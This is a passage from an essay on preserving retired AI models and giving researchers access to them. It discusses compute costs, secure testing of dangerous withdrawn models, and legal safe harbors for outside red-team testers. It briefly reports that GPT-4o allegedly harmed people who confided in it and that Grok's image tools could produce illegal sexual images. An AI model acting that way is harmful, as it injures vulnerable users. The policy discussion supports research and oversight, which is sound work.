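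Readers of the copy of Mowshowitz's post on the forum LessWrong, titled *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, also questioned the company's claim. One expected that running a model once a month would take negligible computing power, unless its software was hard to reinstall. Another asked how OpenAI managed to offer around 100 models in its API. OpenAI's example suggests that a large company can afford to serve many models, but it doesn't show that each additional one is free.

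If ten research groups shared the $62,000, each would pay about $6,200 a year for computing. A law firm or a well-funded laboratory could afford that, but many students and journalists could not. Ordinary API customers pay much less because thousands of them share the same machines. Public funding for a few days of free access a year would help and would cost far less than keeping every model ready.

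### Models withdrawn because they were dangerous

How to reopen a dangerous model for inspection depends on who it could hurt. GPT-4o allegedly harmed people who confided in it for weeks or months. Researchers could test it through an API with little risk to such users, as long as nobody put it back into a consumer app. Grok's image tools would be harder to reopen, because testing whether they still produce sexual images of children could itself create illegal material. Only people with legal authority should run that test.

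A model that can break into well-protected computers, like the research model OpenAI locked away in July 2026, shouldn't be available through an ordinary API, and nobody should publish its weights. Investigators could instead work at a secure site, where they would submit tests for staff to run against imitation servers with no internet connection. Someone would check the results for attack instructions before any results left the building.

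Even a deposit may be too risky for a model like this, because each extra copy gives thieves another target. The developer could instead keep the only copy, with a legal duty to preserve it and to run approved tests on its own computers while outside experts watch. This requires more trust in the company, since its staff could load a different version. The experts could guard against that by comparing some of the model's answers with its saved transcripts.

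The developer should not be the only judge of whether its model is too dangerous to test, because it could claim danger to hide a model that is embarrassing. It could explain the danger to a panel of experts with security clearance, and the panel could reconsider the case every year, since the risk will often fall with time. For example, a criminal gains little by stealing a withdrawn hacking model once anyone can download an equally capable one.

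### Legal protection for testers

Researchers with access to a model may still be penalized for testing it properly. To find out whether a chatbot helps people build weapons, a researcher has to ask it for help, which the company's terms may forbid. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that none fully protected outside testers. Companies could suspend researchers' accounts or sue them under laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protection. In The New York Times' copyright suit, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

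Google, OpenAI and Meta offered partial protection, which covered people who looked for traditional security flaws, such as ways into other users' accounts. But Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to some academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the study. The study reviewed policies from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, so some may have changed.

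Klyman and colleagues propose two safe harbors. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under the technical one, it also promises not to suspend or slow down vetted researchers' accounts for this work. If companies don't adopt these protections voluntarily, Klyman and colleagues want lawmakers to impose them.

One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Klyman and colleagues reply that the protection would cover only people who obey the law and follow the disclosure rules, and that a court could check this afterwards. Checking afterwards works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a company has to decide quickly whether to cut off someone who appears to be planning an attack. Outside reviewers could examine some researchers' plans in advance and hear appeals from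 people whose accounts the company had suspended.

Developers may also need some legal protection, as Johnson and Obradovich suggested. Old models often lack newer safeguards, so a company that reopened one for research could worry about being sued over its answers. Lawmakers could limit the protection to supervised research access, so that it wouldn't cover a company that put the model back on sale to the public.

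Safe harbors matter even more for retired models than for current ones. Someone who loses an account with one provider can often reach a current Claude model through another, such as Amazon, but a researcher whom Anthropic banned from its services might have no other way to test the retired Opus 3.
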